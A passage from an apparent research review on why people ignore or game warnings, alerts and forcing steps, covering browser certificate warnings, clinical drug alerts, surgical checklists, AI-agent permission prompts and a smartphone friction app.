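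Other remarks suggest that habit is only part of the explanation. One doctor described the process as "it's an ECG one, cancel, it's an ACD one, cancel", which involves recognizing each type of alert before dismissing it. Newton and colleagues caution that a fast dismissal can reflect efficient recognition, and some doctors found alerts useful even when they overrode them quickly. New doctors also watched colleagues click alerts away and complain about them, so some may have adopted the routine before they had much practice themselves. People become less aware of an action as it becomes automatic, so they are least able to report their strongest habits in interviews.

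Software developers give similar accounts of permission prompts, in which an AI agent needs the user's approval before an action such as changing a file. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, surveyed 107 practitioners about these prompts. About a third said they had become less careful over time, and in interviews, one developer described clicking through repeated prompts without looking closely. But 77% said they check more carefully when a request involves writing or deleting something or gaining wider access to the computer. If the appearance of a prompt were enough to trigger approval, its content would make no difference. Either people develop separate habits for familiar kinds of request, or they still glance at each one to see what kind it is. They may also overestimate how careful they are.

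### Which forcing steps become routine

The evidence on habit applies best to forcing steps that always accept the same action, such as pressing a button to request advice. A step that requires people to give their own answer before they see the advice is harder to turn into a routine, because the right answer depends on the case. But if nine in ten claims are payable, answering "Pay" can still become routine.

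Requiring people to type something does not necessarily stop them from learning a routine. A List Apart's *Never Use a Warning When you Mean Undo* cites the game Guild Wars, in which players must type a character's name before deleting it, and warns that such measures do not always work. The name varies, but a player can still learn to click, type and confirm as a single sequence. A step is weaker still if people can easily skip it. The physicians in Singapore could have given a reason, but they practiced dismissing the alert instead. One of the Australian doctors, by contrast, said that having to justify an override forced them at least to skim the alert, because "you can't just say ignore".

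A compulsory wait, by contrast, delays the practiced click by much longer than the second or so that people in the experiments needed to stop an old response. The delay helps someone who already has a reason to reconsider, but it doesn't provide a reason, and people can still click automatically when the wait ends.

Habit also explains the claims handlers' stock phrase, which habituation could not. But using a phrase becomes automatic only after it has worked a few times, so the handlers must first have discovered that the software would accept it.

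## The view that ignoring most prompts is reasonable

Some researchers think people who dismiss a prompt unread are often right to do so, rather than slipping because their attention has faded or a habit has taken over. On this account, people learn from experience that a particular prompt rarely matters, so they stop spending time on it.

Cormac Herley, a security researcher at Microsoft, argued on economic grounds in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009) that users who ignore security advice are behaving rationally, because following it would burden them more than the attacks it guards against. If the same is true of other prompts, making them more noticeable will not help for long. Designers would have to make them quicker to deal with or more often relevant, or give users more to lose by missing one.

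### When reading a prompt pays

Suppose an AI agent asks an office worker for permission before each action. Reading a prompt takes 8 seconds, and one prompt in 500 flags a real problem. If the worker misses the problem, fixing it takes 20 minutes. Reading all 500 prompts takes about 67 minutes and saves only those 20, so the worker spends less time by approving everything and fixing the problem afterwards.

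Now suppose colleagues have to spend 10 hours restoring files lost through the same miss. The 67 minutes of reading then saves the employer those 10 hours.

| For 500 prompts | Worker | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reading | 67 min | 67 min |
| Cost of missing the one real problem | 20 min | 600 min |
| Net result if reading always catches it | −47 min | +533 min |
| Net result if reading catches it half the time | −57 min | +233 min |

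In general, reading pays when

c < p × H

where c is the cost of reading one prompt, p is the share of prompts that flag a real problem, and H is the cost of missing one. The break-even value of p is c divided by H. For the worker, that is 8 seconds divided by 1,200, or one prompt in 150. For the employer, it is 8 divided by 36,000, or one in 4,500. If the true share lies anywhere between those two figures, the employer wants the worker to read and the worker has no selfish reason to do so.

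People who read a prompt can still miss the problem, and people who don't read it may catch the problem some other way. If d is the difference that reading makes to the chance of catching it, the condition becomes

c < p × d × H

The employer in the example gains as long as reading catches more than one in nine real problems. Careful readers also sometimes refuse harmless requests. If they refuse 1% of them, and each refusal wastes five minutes, that adds an average of about 3 seconds per prompt.

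Even a very accurate detector can leave p low, because p also depends on the base rate, which is how common the problem is. If a browser flags 99% of attacks and 1% of safe visits, and one visit in 10,000 is an attack, then 10,000 visits will produce about one genuine warning and 100 false alarms. A user who assumes every warning is false will be right about 99% of the time.

### Herley's case against security advice

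Herley applies the same condition as above to advice, comparing a year of effort with a year of risk. If an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim loses 10 hours, advice that removed the risk completely would be worth following only if it took less than about one second a day.

Herley applied this to the advice that people should inspect web addresses to spot phishing sites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords. An estimated 0.37% of users fell for phishing each year. If each victim lost 10 hours, the average loss was 2.2 minutes per user per year. Inspecting addresses for a minute a day would take 365 minutes a year, over 160 times as long. Including stolen money did not change the result much, because banks generally refunded it and US rules limited a customer's liability to $50 if they reported the loss within two days.

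Herley also gave the example of certificate warnings. A website proves its identity to the browser with a digital certificate, and the browser warns the user if something is wrong with the certificate. The cause is nearly always an expired or badly set up certificate on a legitimate site. Herley wrote that practically 100% of these warnings are false alarms and that he knew of no user whom one had saved from harm.

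Security experts tend to describe the worst that could happen, whereas users respond to what usually happens. Herley concluded that users often understand the risks better than the experts do. He inferred this from their behavior, reasoning that people who ignore the advice must have decided it wasn't worth the effort. But people who had never considered the effort, or had stopped noticing the advice, would behave the same way. His calculation shows that ignoring the advice can be reasonable, but not that people ignore it for that reason.

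The estimated benefit of certificate warnings is also less reliable than their estimated burden on users. Herley noted that phishing sites hardly ever used certificates, because attackers preferred to go without one rather than risk triggering a warning. The warnings may therefore have deterred some attacks, and this benefit would not be included in a count of the users they rescued.

### False alarms in web browsers

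In *Crying Wolf*, Sunshine, Egelman and colleagues (2009) surveyed 409 people about certificate warnings, then had 100 others look up information online and encounter one. When the warning blocked their bank's website, 90% of those using Firefox 2 or Internet Explorer 7 overrode it, compared with 55% of those using Firefox 3, which had a more elaborate warning. On a university library's website, where there was less to lose, the figures were 95% for Firefox 2, 100% for Internet Explorer 7 and 60% for Firefox 3. These small increases fit the idea that people weigh the stakes, but 90% is a high override rate for a bank's website.

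The laboratory itself probably raised these figures. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, describe a later replication in which more than 40% of participants said that the setting had influenced them, either because they felt safe there or because they wanted to finish the task. Akhawe and Felt avoided this problem by using data that Firefox and Chrome collected from consenting users during ordinary browsing. Their data covered more than 25 million warnings, mostly from May and June 2013. These are the shares that users overrode:

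| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious software on the site | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing site | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Problem with the certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Nearly all warnings in the first two rows were genuine, while many certificate warnings were false alarms. In both browsers, people were much more likely to heed the accurate kinds, as the view predicts. By 2013 people had been ignoring computer warnings for many years, yet most still turned back when the warning was genuine.

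The gap between the browsers is harder to explain by accuracy. Part of it arises because Firefox by default remembered a user's decision to trust a site, whereas Chrome repeated the warning on every visit. Suppose someone heeds the warning on one site but visits a second site nine times despite its warning. That person overrides one warning out of two in Firefox, but nine out of ten in Chrome. Chrome also did not let users override certificate warnings on some important sites, such as PayPal, which removed many of the cases where people would have been most careful. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this accounts for at most 15 of the 37 percentage points between the browsers. The wording and appearance of the warnings probably contributed too.

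The number of clicks apparently did not determine how often people overrode browser warnings. Firefox users overrode certificate warnings less often than Chrome users, and doing so took three clicks in Firefox and one in Chrome. But Chrome users also overrode warnings about malicious software more often, even though that took two clicks in Chrome and one in Firefox. About 85% of the Firefox users who reached the last click on a certificate warning completed it. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once, and that further clicks rarely change their minds. This implies that a forcing step that adds friction without requiring thought will do little to stop a user who has already concluded that the prompt is irrelevant.

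Chrome's certificate warnings also showed the fault. The most common was a certificate from an issuer the browser did not recognize. It made up 56% of the total, and users overrode 82% of these warnings. Expired certificates made up 18%, and users overrode 57%. About half of the users who overrode an unrecognized-issuer warning took less than 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates. Akhawe and Felt read this as a sign of fatigue from frequent warnings. They also point out that an expired certificate may surprise people because the site worked before, whereas an unrecognized issuer produces the same warning on every visit. If that explains the difference, people were responding sensibly to the information in the warning.

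Repetition and irrelevance are hard to separate here because the most frequent warnings were also the most likely to be false. But repetition was fairly light. Chrome recorded an average of fewer than four certificate warnings per browser in about a month, compared with hundreds of images a day in the brain scanner experiments. The kind of habituation seen in those experiments seems unlikely to explain a 70% override rate on its own.

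Heeding a warning does not prove that someone judged it accurate, either. Kaiser, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting Security Warnings to Counter Online Disinformation*, tested eight full-page warnings about unreliable websites on 238 people. The warnings often led people to choose another source, but the size of the effect did not seem to depend on how well people understood them or how much harm they feared. Kaiser and colleagues suggest that people may simply have been avoiding the friction. This is still compatible with weighing the drawbacks of heeding a warning, since turning back has few when another site offers the same information. But a high rate of adherence can come from a convenient alternative as well as from trust in the warning.

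### Irrelevant alerts in clinics

Clinical software produces far more alerts than browsers do. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (Alruwaili, Paul-Chima and Nneoma, 2026) reports that clinicians consistently override more than 90% of drug interaction alerts. Many of these overrides are justified, because the clinician has information about the patient that the software lacks.

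Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested two explanations for what clinicians call alert fatigue. One was cognitive overload, in which clinicians receive more information than they have the time or mental capacity to sort, so they miss the relevant alerts among the irrelevant ones. The other was desensitization, which is close to habituation. Overload combines being too busy to judge each alert with having learned that most alerts are useless, and only the second matches Herley's view.

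The data covered 93 physicians and 19 nurse practitioners at a network of health centers in and around New York City between January 2010 and June 2013. Together, these clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician saw more than 4,000 reminders and nearly 1,000 drug alerts a year. Clinicians accepted roughly a fifth of the reminders but fewer than 1% of the drug alerts.

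Ancker and colleagues could not check the relevance of more than a million alerts by hand, so they used repetition as a stand-in. They counted an alert as a repeat if the same clinician had already seen it for the same patient in the same year. For the typical clinician, 26% of reminders and 32% of drug alerts were repeats.

The overload hypothesis predicted that clinicians would accept fewer alerts if they had more work, more complex work or a larger share of repeats. After adjustment for the other factors, the results for reminders were:

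| Difference between clinicians | Difference in acceptance rate |
|---|---|
| One more reminder per visit | 30% lower |
| Share of repeats 5 percentage points higher | 10% lower |
| 100 more visits a year | no significant difference |
| One more drug alert per visit | 91% higher |

These differences are relative, so a rate 30% lower than 20% is 14%. The amount of work made no difference, which counts against the idea that clinicians ignore reminders because they are busy. The effects of volume and repeats fit the idea that clinicians learn which alerts are worth their time. The last row does not fit overload, and Ancker and colleagues suspect that some unmeasured feature of the patients, such as taking many medicines, explains it. For drug alerts, repeats had an effect of similar size, but it was not significant after adjustment, perhaps because acceptance was already so close to zero.

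The comparison is between clinicians, so it does not establish cause. A clinician who ignores a reminder about a vaccination will probably see it again at the patient's next visit, so low acceptance could lead to more repeats and more reminders per visit, as well as result from them. Clinicians overrode 88% of repeated reminders if they had overridden the first one, but only 52% if they had accepted it. The higher rate could reflect considered decisions about particular patients, or clinicians who override everything.

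The difference between nurse practitioners and physicians is a more direct hint that the value of the information affects whether clinicians accept an alert. Nurse practitioners accepted 0.9% of drug alerts and physicians 0.2%, and the difference remained after adjustment for how ill their patients were. Ancker and colleagues suggest that nurse practitioners may have had less training in pharmacology. If so, the alerts would be more useful to them because they would be less likely to know the information already. Ancker and colleagues also mention that nurse practitioners may be more inclined to follow guidelines. The sample included only 19 nurse practitioners.

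### Do responses to a new alert decline?

To test desensitization, Ancker and colleagues looked at reminders that the health centers introduced during the study. If repetition makes clinicians less responsive, they should accept a new reminder most often in its first months. Six reminders had been in use for at least six months and had reached enough clinicians (46 in all) to analyze. Acceptance peaked early and then dropped for only one, a flu vaccination reminder for patients over 65. The drop probably occurred because more patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere as the season went on. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for six months and then slowly fell. The remaining three had no clear pattern.

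Ancker and colleagues concluded that the desensitization hypothesis had failed. But six reminders are not many, and these clinicians were already receiving about 80 a week in the same system. If habituation carries over between alerts that look alike, responses to a new reminder would start at the low level already reached with the old ones, so there would be no early decline to observe.

A study of a different kind of alert did find that responses declined. In *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts* (2012), Embi and Leonard randomly assigned 178 physicians to receive alerts about patients who might be suitable for a clinical trial, then followed them for 36 weeks. The physicians responded to about half of the alerts at first and about 35% at the end. Fierce Healthcare's *EHR alerts help recruit patients for clinical trials* gives the decline as 2.7% every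 two weeks. Ancker and colleagues describe it as 2.7% a week, but at that rate the response rate would have fallen below 20%.

The analysis followed responses over time among physicians who all received the alerts, so the random assignment does not show that repetition caused the decline. Physicians received only 907 alerts in total, about five each, or one every seven weeks. That spacing leaves plenty of time to recover from habituation and little opportunity to form a habit. Physicians may instead have responded less because they learned that few of the flagged patients were suitable, or because they lost interest in a trial that mainly benefited the researchers running it. The response rates cannot confirm either explanation. At the end of the 36 weeks, physicians were still responding to about a third of the alerts.

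That partial response doesn't fit well with a strict version of Herley's view. If all the alerts look equally likely to matter, the break-even formula implies reading either all of them or none. Ancker and colleagues mention a possible explanation called probability matching, in which people respond to a signal about as often as it has proved useful. Someone who has found a third of the alerts useful would respond to about a third of them. Such a person has learned how often the alerts matter but isn't making the best use of that knowledge. Physicians may also have been choosing the alerts that seemed most relevant, which would make a partial response sensible.

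### Why people miss the prompt that looks different

The view works best for prompts that people cannot tell apart without reading them. If the important prompt looks different, ignoring it is much harder to defend. Suppose the office worker could recognize the one serious prompt in 500 with a half-second glance. Glancing at all 500 would take about four minutes and save 20 minutes. Even a worker who did not care about the employer's losses should therefore keep glancing.

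People nevertheless miss prompts of this kind. In the notification experiment by Vance and colleagues, many people who met a website's browser-extension request after a run of routine messages said they had not noticed it. A person cannot judge the relevance of a message without noticing it, so faded attention or an automatic click is a better explanation for granting the request than a reasonable inference that messages in that setting were harmless. Clinical evidence also supports this explanation. Ancker and colleagues cite a review of patient records in which the only factor linked to inappropriate overrides of drug-interaction alerts was the number of noncritical alerts that arrived at the same time.

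The accounts can also apply to the same worker in sequence. A worker may decide, correctly, that the first hundred prompts were a waste of time and start dismissing new ones unread. Dismissing them then becomes automatic, and the worker no longer weighs whether to read them, even after the prompts have become more important.

Rare problems are also hard to learn about from experience. If one prompt in 500 involves a real problem, 82% of workers will meet none in their first 100 prompts, and 37% will meet none in their first 500. Their experience would be the same if the prompts never mattered. Workers who approve everything unread learn even less, because they discover a problem only if they later hear about its consequences. People can therefore learn correctly that a prompt is usually irrelevant without learning whether problems are rare enough to justify ignoring it.

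Researchers could test this account against the others by changing the stakes while keeping the prompt the same. If workers ignore a prompt because it rarely matters to them, they should start reading it again when they learn that the error rate has risen or when they become responsible for the losses. They would change more slowly if they were ignoring it because of habituation or habit.

### When the AI is nearly always right

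A warning appears only when software has detected a possible problem, whereas a forcing step usually appears before every decision. The share of forcing steps that matter is therefore the AI's error rate, which falls as the AI improves.

The claims handlers at the invented insurer spent 90 seconds on the step in their first week, or 25 hours for every 1,000 claims. The step raised the share of AI errors they caught from two in ten to six in ten. If it kept doing so as the AI became more accurate, each additional error caught would cost much more:

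| AI errors per 1,000 claims | Additional errors caught | Handler time per additional error caught |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 38 minutes |
| 10 | 4 | 6 hours 15 minutes |
| 1 | 0.4 | 62 hours 30 minutes |

At the highest error rate, the step is worthwhile for the insurer if a wrong decision does more harm than losing 38 minutes of a handler's time. At the lowest, the harm must exceed the loss of a week and a half of work. That second threshold is probably too low, because the errors that remain in a very accurate system are likely to be harder to spot. If a wrong decision does less harm than the threshold, the handlers are right to stop thinking about each claim, and the insurer would do better to remove the step than to make it more engaging.

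In the experiments on forcing steps by Buçinca, Tao, Ghosh and their colleagues, between a quarter and three fifths of the cases contained an error, so participants had good reason to think carefully. Someone using a system that is wrong once in 100 cases has far less to gain from each careful answer and, from the first week, may put in less effort than those participants did.

Even when careful thought is worthwhile for the insurer, it may not be for the handlers, who do not pay for wrongly settled claims. They have to complete the step, but they can choose how much thought to put into it.

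## The view that people learn to satisfy the step without thinking

On this view, people who meet a forcing step often enough learn how little they can do to get past it, and then do only that. A claims handler who has to type a reason, for example, can do so without thinking about the claim, because software can check only that a reason was typed. Handlers still notice the step and may know exactly what it is for. They do the minimum because their employer counts settled claims, and nobody sees or rewards the thinking behind them.

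In *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, de Jong (2026) suggests that users may learn to respond to a repeated prompt "without critically engaging with it". De Jong calls this habituation, although learning what to answer is closer to gaming. De Jong supports this conjecture with research on warnings rather than data on forcing steps. De Jong also points out that employers mostly adopt AI to speed decisions up, whereas forcing steps slow them down. Professionals with productivity targets have little time for reflection, and their employer may prefer a rival product that gives the same advice without the forcing steps.

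Gaming should start and stop differently from fading attention. A handler needs to see only once that the form accepts "ok" as a reason, and can then tell a colleague who has never used the software. A two-week holiday would not make the handler forget this, but the handler would probably start giving real reasons again as soon as a supervisor began reading them.

### The cheapest response to each step

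Every forcing step has a response that gets the user past it with the least effort. Most of these responses leave a trace in the system's logs.

| What the user must do | Cheapest valid response | Trace in the logs |
|---|---|---|
| Answer before seeing the advice | Enter anything, then switch to the AI's answer | First answers no better than guesses; instant revision |
| Wait 30 seconds | Do something else until the timer ends | No activity in the window, then a click |
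| Request the advice | Press the button immediately | Very short response time |
| Give a reason | Type a stock phrase or pick any menu item | The same text in case after case |
| Explain why the AI is right | Paste the AI's own explanation back | Text that closely matches the AI's |
| Complete a checklist | Tick every box in one go | Ticks a fraction of a second apart |

None of these traces proves that someone failed to think. Someone may do nothing on screen for the 30 seconds because they are forming a judgment. An instant revision can be honest, since people sometimes see immediately that the advice is better than their own guess. Two similar cases may deserve the same reason, word for word.

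Throwaway first answers are also harder to detect when one answer is usually right. If nine in ten claims are payable, a handler who enters "Pay" every time will be right 90% of the time, compared with 50% from random guessing. The pattern shows up only in the claims the insurer should refuse, where this handler's first answer is always wrong.

People can also misjudge which response takes the least time. *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* reports that clinicians saved no time by postponing an alert about a patient's smoking instead of completing it, partly because the alert came back. Busy people may still choose a response that clears the screen now, even if it means more work later.

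### Meaningless reasons in prescribing software

Hospitals that require a reason for overriding an alert have a record of what people enter to get past the alert. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues analyzed such a record from two hospitals in Riyadh in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (2022). Between June 2015 and December 2017, the software produced 4.4 million medication alerts, and physicians overrode 95% of them. For each override, they had to choose a reason from a menu, and then a free-text box appeared.

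| Recorded reason | Share of overrides |
|---|---|
| "Physician Approved Override" | 43.4% |
| "No Overridden Reason Selected" | 37.7% |
| "Physician Reviewed Drug Interaction" | 7.8% |
| "Physician Clinical Judgement" | 5.5% |
| Other menu items | 5.4% |
| Free text | 0.3% |

The first two entries, which make up 81% of the total, give no reason. Physicians rarely used the free-text box, and 68% of the 13,461 entries they typed there were nonsense, such as "S", "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

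Their decisions were much better than the reasons they gave. Two clinical pharmacists checked 307 of the overrides against the patients' records and judged 79.5% of them appropriate. The sample overrepresented rare types of alert, and weighting each type by how often it occurred would raise the figure to roughly 87%. Most of the empty reasons must therefore have accompanied sound decisions. Drug allergy alerts were the worrying exception, with the pharmacists approving only 62% of the sampled overrides for one type and 43% for another.

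These figures apply fairly well to forcing steps that require a reason, because they show what people enter when the system accepts any entry. But the physicians were defending a drug choice they had already made when the alert appeared. Requiring people to give a reason before they accept AI advice is more likely to affect their decision. The figures also don't show whether the reasons got worse over time.

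More sensible override reasons do not prove that people thought about the alert. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined an alert that recommended blood pressure medication for patients with chronic kidney disease. When doctors overrode it, they most often chose reasons such as "will repeat the blood pressure measurement". The paper interprets this as a sign that they had read and understood the recommendation. They may have, but picking a plausible reason from a menu takes no more effort than picking a meaningless one. One of the junior doctors whom Newton and colleagues interviewed had never learned how to respond to alerts and said, "you just choose something that makes sense".

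The behavior of doctors who accepted the kidney alert's recommendation is just as hard to interpret. When they placed the order using the default that the software had already ticked, they signed it only about a third of the time. The paper suggests that they changed their minds, but some may instead have accepted the default to close the alert quickly.

### When the cheap way out is closed

Designers can respond by removing the easy answer. A hard stop blocks an order until the clinician takes some further step, usually a call to the pharmacy. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a trial of a nearly hard stop. The alert concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and an antibiotic that makes patients on warfarin much more likely to bleed. The researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians at two University of Pennsylvania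 hospitals to either the alert or the usual practice, in which a pharmacist phoned them about the risk.

The desired outcome was that the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 57% of the 194 alerts in the first group. In the other group, it happened on 13.5% of the 148 occasions when the alert would have appeared.

Clinicians could get around the block by calling the pharmacist or by entering in the alert window that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. A false entry would have been easier than a call, yet clinicians used this reason for only seven alerts, and some of those entries may have been true. This is evidence against a cynical version of the gaming account. Clinicians may be far less willing to record a specific falsehood about a patient than to type "CCCC". Or many may not have known about this option, because the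 alert's text mentioned only the call to the pharmacy.

The alert worked best in the first three months. The share of desired responses then steadily declined, although the two groups still differed at the end. Strom and Schinnar suggest that the effect may have begun to wear off. Only 55 clinicians triggered the alert, about three and a half times each on average, so they had little opportunity to get used to it or form a habit. Colleagues may have told one another how to get past it, but the trial did not measure this. With so few alerts, part of the decline could also be due to chance.

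The alert delayed or prevented treatment for four patients. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not receive it as a preventive treatment. Two others received warfarin one and three days late. A review of the patients' records found no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, but the hospital's ethics board still stopped the trial early because of these cases. The board had earlier questioned whether it was ethical to deny the alert to the comparison group.

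A forcing step is milder than a hard stop, since people can continue once they answer. The trial is still relevant to designers who want to close every shortcut, because some people need one for a good reason.

### What surgical teams tick and what they do

In *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025) used video recordings of 45 gynecological operations at a hospital in Copenhagen to compare the ticks on a surgical checklist with the checks themselves. The checklist had 28 items in three phases: before anesthesia, before the first incision (the "time-out") and before the patient left the room. A nurse ticked the items on a computer. Teams completed 89% of the items according to this record, but only 47% according to the video.

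| Item | Ticked in the record | Completed on video |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the patient's identity (time-out) | 100% | 100% |
| Confirm the procedure (time-out) | 100% | 100% |
| Introduce the team | 96% | 7% |
| Confirm the patient's position | 96% | 0% |
| Check the anesthesia machine and medication | 69% | 2% |

The teams did some of the items that were scored as incomplete on video. An item counted only if someone said it aloud at the right time. Staff checked the anesthesia machine without announcing it, and discussed the patient's position before anesthesia instead of during the time-out. They counted instruments and sponges in every operation, but often so early that the count might no longer be correct when the surgeon closed the wound. The record also sometimes understated completion. Every team confirmed the patient's identity before anesthesia, but the nurse ticked that item in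 only 87% of operations.

However, the final phase was ticked in 42 operations but appears on video in only 36, so at least six times it was ticked without taking place as the checklist required. The typical time-out covered eight items in about 42 seconds.

A Belgian study of 212 operations on blood vessels also found a gap between reported and observed time-outs. *Mining the Gap*, a commentary by Turley and Brindle (2026), relays the study's suggestion that habitual use may degrade into "obedient tick-boxing" to satisfy administrators. Even when a team goes through the list aloud, its members may not be listening. *Surgical safety checklist*, a letter by Tartaglia and Matos (2022), describes a trial in which researchers inserted errors, such as a wrong name or a wrong side, into 120 time-outs in children's surgery, and the teams called out 54% of the errors.

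Each of these studies measured teams only once, so they cannot show that teams once did better. *Implementation of the WHO Surgical Safety Checklist in an Ethiopian Referral Hospital* does report a decline. Staff used the paper checklist in 89% of operations in May 2012, soon after their training, and in 18% that November. They skipped the form instead of faking it, presumably because an operation could go ahead without it. If software had required them to tick every box before continuing, the records would have shown full use despite the same loss of interest.

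Adding a step does not always make people more perfunctory. *No signs of check-list fatigue*, a before-and-after study at three Swiss hospitals, found that adding a briefing during the operation improved the quality of the existing pre-operative briefing.

Surgical checklists differ from most forcing steps in AI-assisted work because they coordinate a team, and the person who ticks a box may not be the person who should have done the check. The mismatch between ticks and actions is more likely to apply elsewhere, because it can occur in any software that records only whether a step was completed.

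### Low-effort answers in AI-assisted work

Some users of AI systems give low-effort answers the first time they see a forcing step, as a few students did in Tao and colleagues' experiment. Others do more than the step requires, as the participants did in Ghosh and colleagues' study.

Such brief studies show that people game these steps in AI-assisted work, but not that gaming becomes more common with repetition. If some participants game a step on their first day, the average benefit in an experiment already reflects that. The benefit would shrink with repeated use only if more people discovered the low-effort answer or the same people used it more often.

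Office workers have more opportunity than experiment participants to discover how to satisfy the step without thinking, and more reason to do so. They see the step hundreds of times, talk to colleagues who also use it, and have other work waiting. But unlike participants, they may have to answer for a bad decision.

### The case for the cheap answer

Gaming the step is sometimes reasonable because the step serves no purpose. A physician in Riyadh who wanted to prescribe 9 mg of warfarin had to combine tablets of different strengths, which could set off several duplicate-drug alerts for one correct prescription. The physician has no thoughtful reason to give for overriding such an alert, so entering "CCCC" instead loses no useful information.

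A form may also have no place for what an expert knows. In one of the few meaningful free-text entries in Riyadh, the reason given was that the patient was struggling because different prescriptions ran out at different times, so the patient received them all that day. None of the menu's options covered this. A claims handler with 20 years' experience may likewise think hard about a suspicious claim and type only "looks wrong", because the combination of details that made it suspicious would take ten minutes to write down.

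Sometimes the person completing the step did not make the decision. Junior doctors told Newton and colleagues that they clicked through alerts automatically when a senior colleague had told them which medicine to enter. They had little power to change the decision, so asking them to justify it could not achieve much.

Time pressure is the most common defense. *Awareness and implementation of the time-out procedure among surgical teams* reports that teams in Chinese hospitals scored 76% on a test of their knowledge of the time-out but carried it out only 45% of the time. The paper attributes the gap partly to a serious shortage of doctors. If an employer demands careful reasons but sets a pace that leaves no time for them, employees have to neglect one of the two demands, and the employer usually measures only the pace.

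This defense works better for some steps than for others. A low-effort answer does little harm when the person has already thought about the case or the case needs no thought. Such answers are much harder to defend for the allergy alerts in Riyadh, where many of the overrides were wrong. The defense also fails when the employee saves effort but the employer or a patient bears the losses.

### Stricter checks and better imitations

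An employer who finds "CCCC" in the reason box could set a minimum length, then block repeated text, then require each reason to mention a detail of the case. Each rule removes one easy answer, and people move to the next easiest. They pad their reasons to reach the minimum length and change a few words to get past the ban on repetition. If the reason must mention a detail of the case, they can copy a sentence from the AI's explanation or ask a language model to write one.

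A manager can spot an entry like "CCCC" at a glance, but a fluent paragraph about the claim looks as if someone thought about it, even when no one did. Stricter rules can therefore leave decisions unchanged while removing the evidence that people have stopped thinking.

A person saves time by gaming as long as

g + q × L < h

where g is the time the cheapest valid answer takes, q is the chance that someone catches it, L is the time the person then loses, and h is the time an honest answer takes. At the invented insurer, a stock phrase takes 4 seconds and an honest answer takes 90. Suppose that a supervisor who catches a stock phrase spends half an hour going through the claim with the handler. The supervisor would have to catch about one in 20 to make honesty the quicker choice, which means reading about five of each handler's 100 claims a week. If the handlers switch to AI-written reasons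 that take no longer and fool the supervisor half the time, the supervisor has to read ten.

The objection to stricter checks has limits, because faking a thoughtful answer can require some of the same thinking as giving one. A handler who has to mention a detail of the claim must at least look for one, unless an AI system finds it. If faking a good answer takes as long as giving one, people gain nothing by faking it.

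An attentive observer may be more effective than another rule. *Adherence to the Pediatric Preinduction Checklist Is Improved When Parents Are Engaged* describes 484 safety checklists that staff went through before anesthetizing children. When a parent was present, staff typically completed five of the checkpoints that parents could help with, compared with two when no parent was there. The researchers did not assign parents at random, and parents can prompt staff or supply answers, so the difference does not come only from being watched. But a parent hears what staff say, which ticked boxes do not record. People who review AI advice alone usually have no such observer.

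### Why a new look would not stop gaming

A new color or layout may bring back the attention of people who have stopped noticing a prompt, but people can game a prompt while paying full attention to it. A handler can read every word of a redesigned dialog and type "papers in order" in the reason box again. Moving the box would add a second or two while the handler looked for it.

A junior doctor interviewed by Newton and colleagues doubted that a redesigned alert would still hold attention once it had appeared 20 times in a day, "regardless of whether it's in red or rainbow or purple". That remark is about people no longer looking at the alert, so it does not bear directly on gaming. The stronger argument against redesign is that a new look does not change which answers the software accepts or what the user gains by answering quickly.

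Changing the question is different, because an old answer may no longer fit. If the insurer asked which document supports the decision, "papers in order" would not answer it, and the handlers would have to open the file to find a document to name, at least until they noticed that "claim form" was always a valid answer.

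## The view that some friction keeps working

Some friction still changes what people do after hundreds of repetitions. In 2013, most people who saw a browser warning about malicious software did not continue to the site, even after years of seeing computer warnings. Phone apps that make people pause before opening social media have kept at least part of their effect for weeks or months. On this view, an interruption can keep working after it stops being new if it takes the user time or effort every time, or if it breaks up the user's routine.

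### A six-second wait

The best-studied of these apps is one sec. Its users choose the apps they open too often, such as Instagram. When they try to open a chosen app, one sec shows an animation, usually for six seconds, and then asks whether they still want to open it.

In 2023, the psychologist David Grüning and two colleagues, one of whom developed the app one sec, published a six-week field experiment on it with 280 people. On average, people gave up 36% of their attempts to open a chosen app after one sec interrupted them. By the end, they were also making 37% fewer attempts than in the first week. Together, these two changes cut actual openings by 57%.

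The 57% figure probably compares openings at the end with attempts at the start. For every 100 attempts in the first week, people made about 63 in the sixth, and about 43 of those led to an opening. But if people were already giving up 36 of the first 100, openings fell only from 64 to 43, or by about a third. The 57% is an estimate of the reduction compared with having no interruption, and it assumes that every early attempt would otherwise have led to an opening.

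The researchers also ran an online experiment with 500 people to test which part of the interruption mattered. Offering people a way to back out had the strongest effect on how many video clips they watched. The delay helped too, but a message encouraging them to deliberate did not.

### Thirteen weeks of use

*A Longitudinal In-the-Wild Investigation of Design Frictions to Prevent Smartphone Overuse* (Haliburton, Grüning and colleagues, 2024) examined past records from 1,039 existing users of the app one sec. They had used it for 13.4 weeks on average, and it had interrupted them 1.3 million times in total. Their attempts to open the apps they had chosen fell steeply at first and began to level off after about 20 days.

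The share of attempts that people gave up also fell. This could mean that the wait was becoming less effective, or that fewer of the remaining attempts were careless. For example, if someone makes 20 attempts a day, ten of them careless, and the wait stops eight of those ten, that person gives up 40% of attempts. If the careless attempts later drop to five and the wait stops four of them, the share falls to 27% (4 of 15), even though the wait still stops 80% of careless attempts.

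One user had stopped opening apps mindlessly and said, "when I click on it I tend to have an objective". Another reported that "my brain has gotten used to the waiting before an app opens", and that the wait no longer stopped them as often. The records cannot show which experience was more common, because they don't include the reason for each attempt to open an app.

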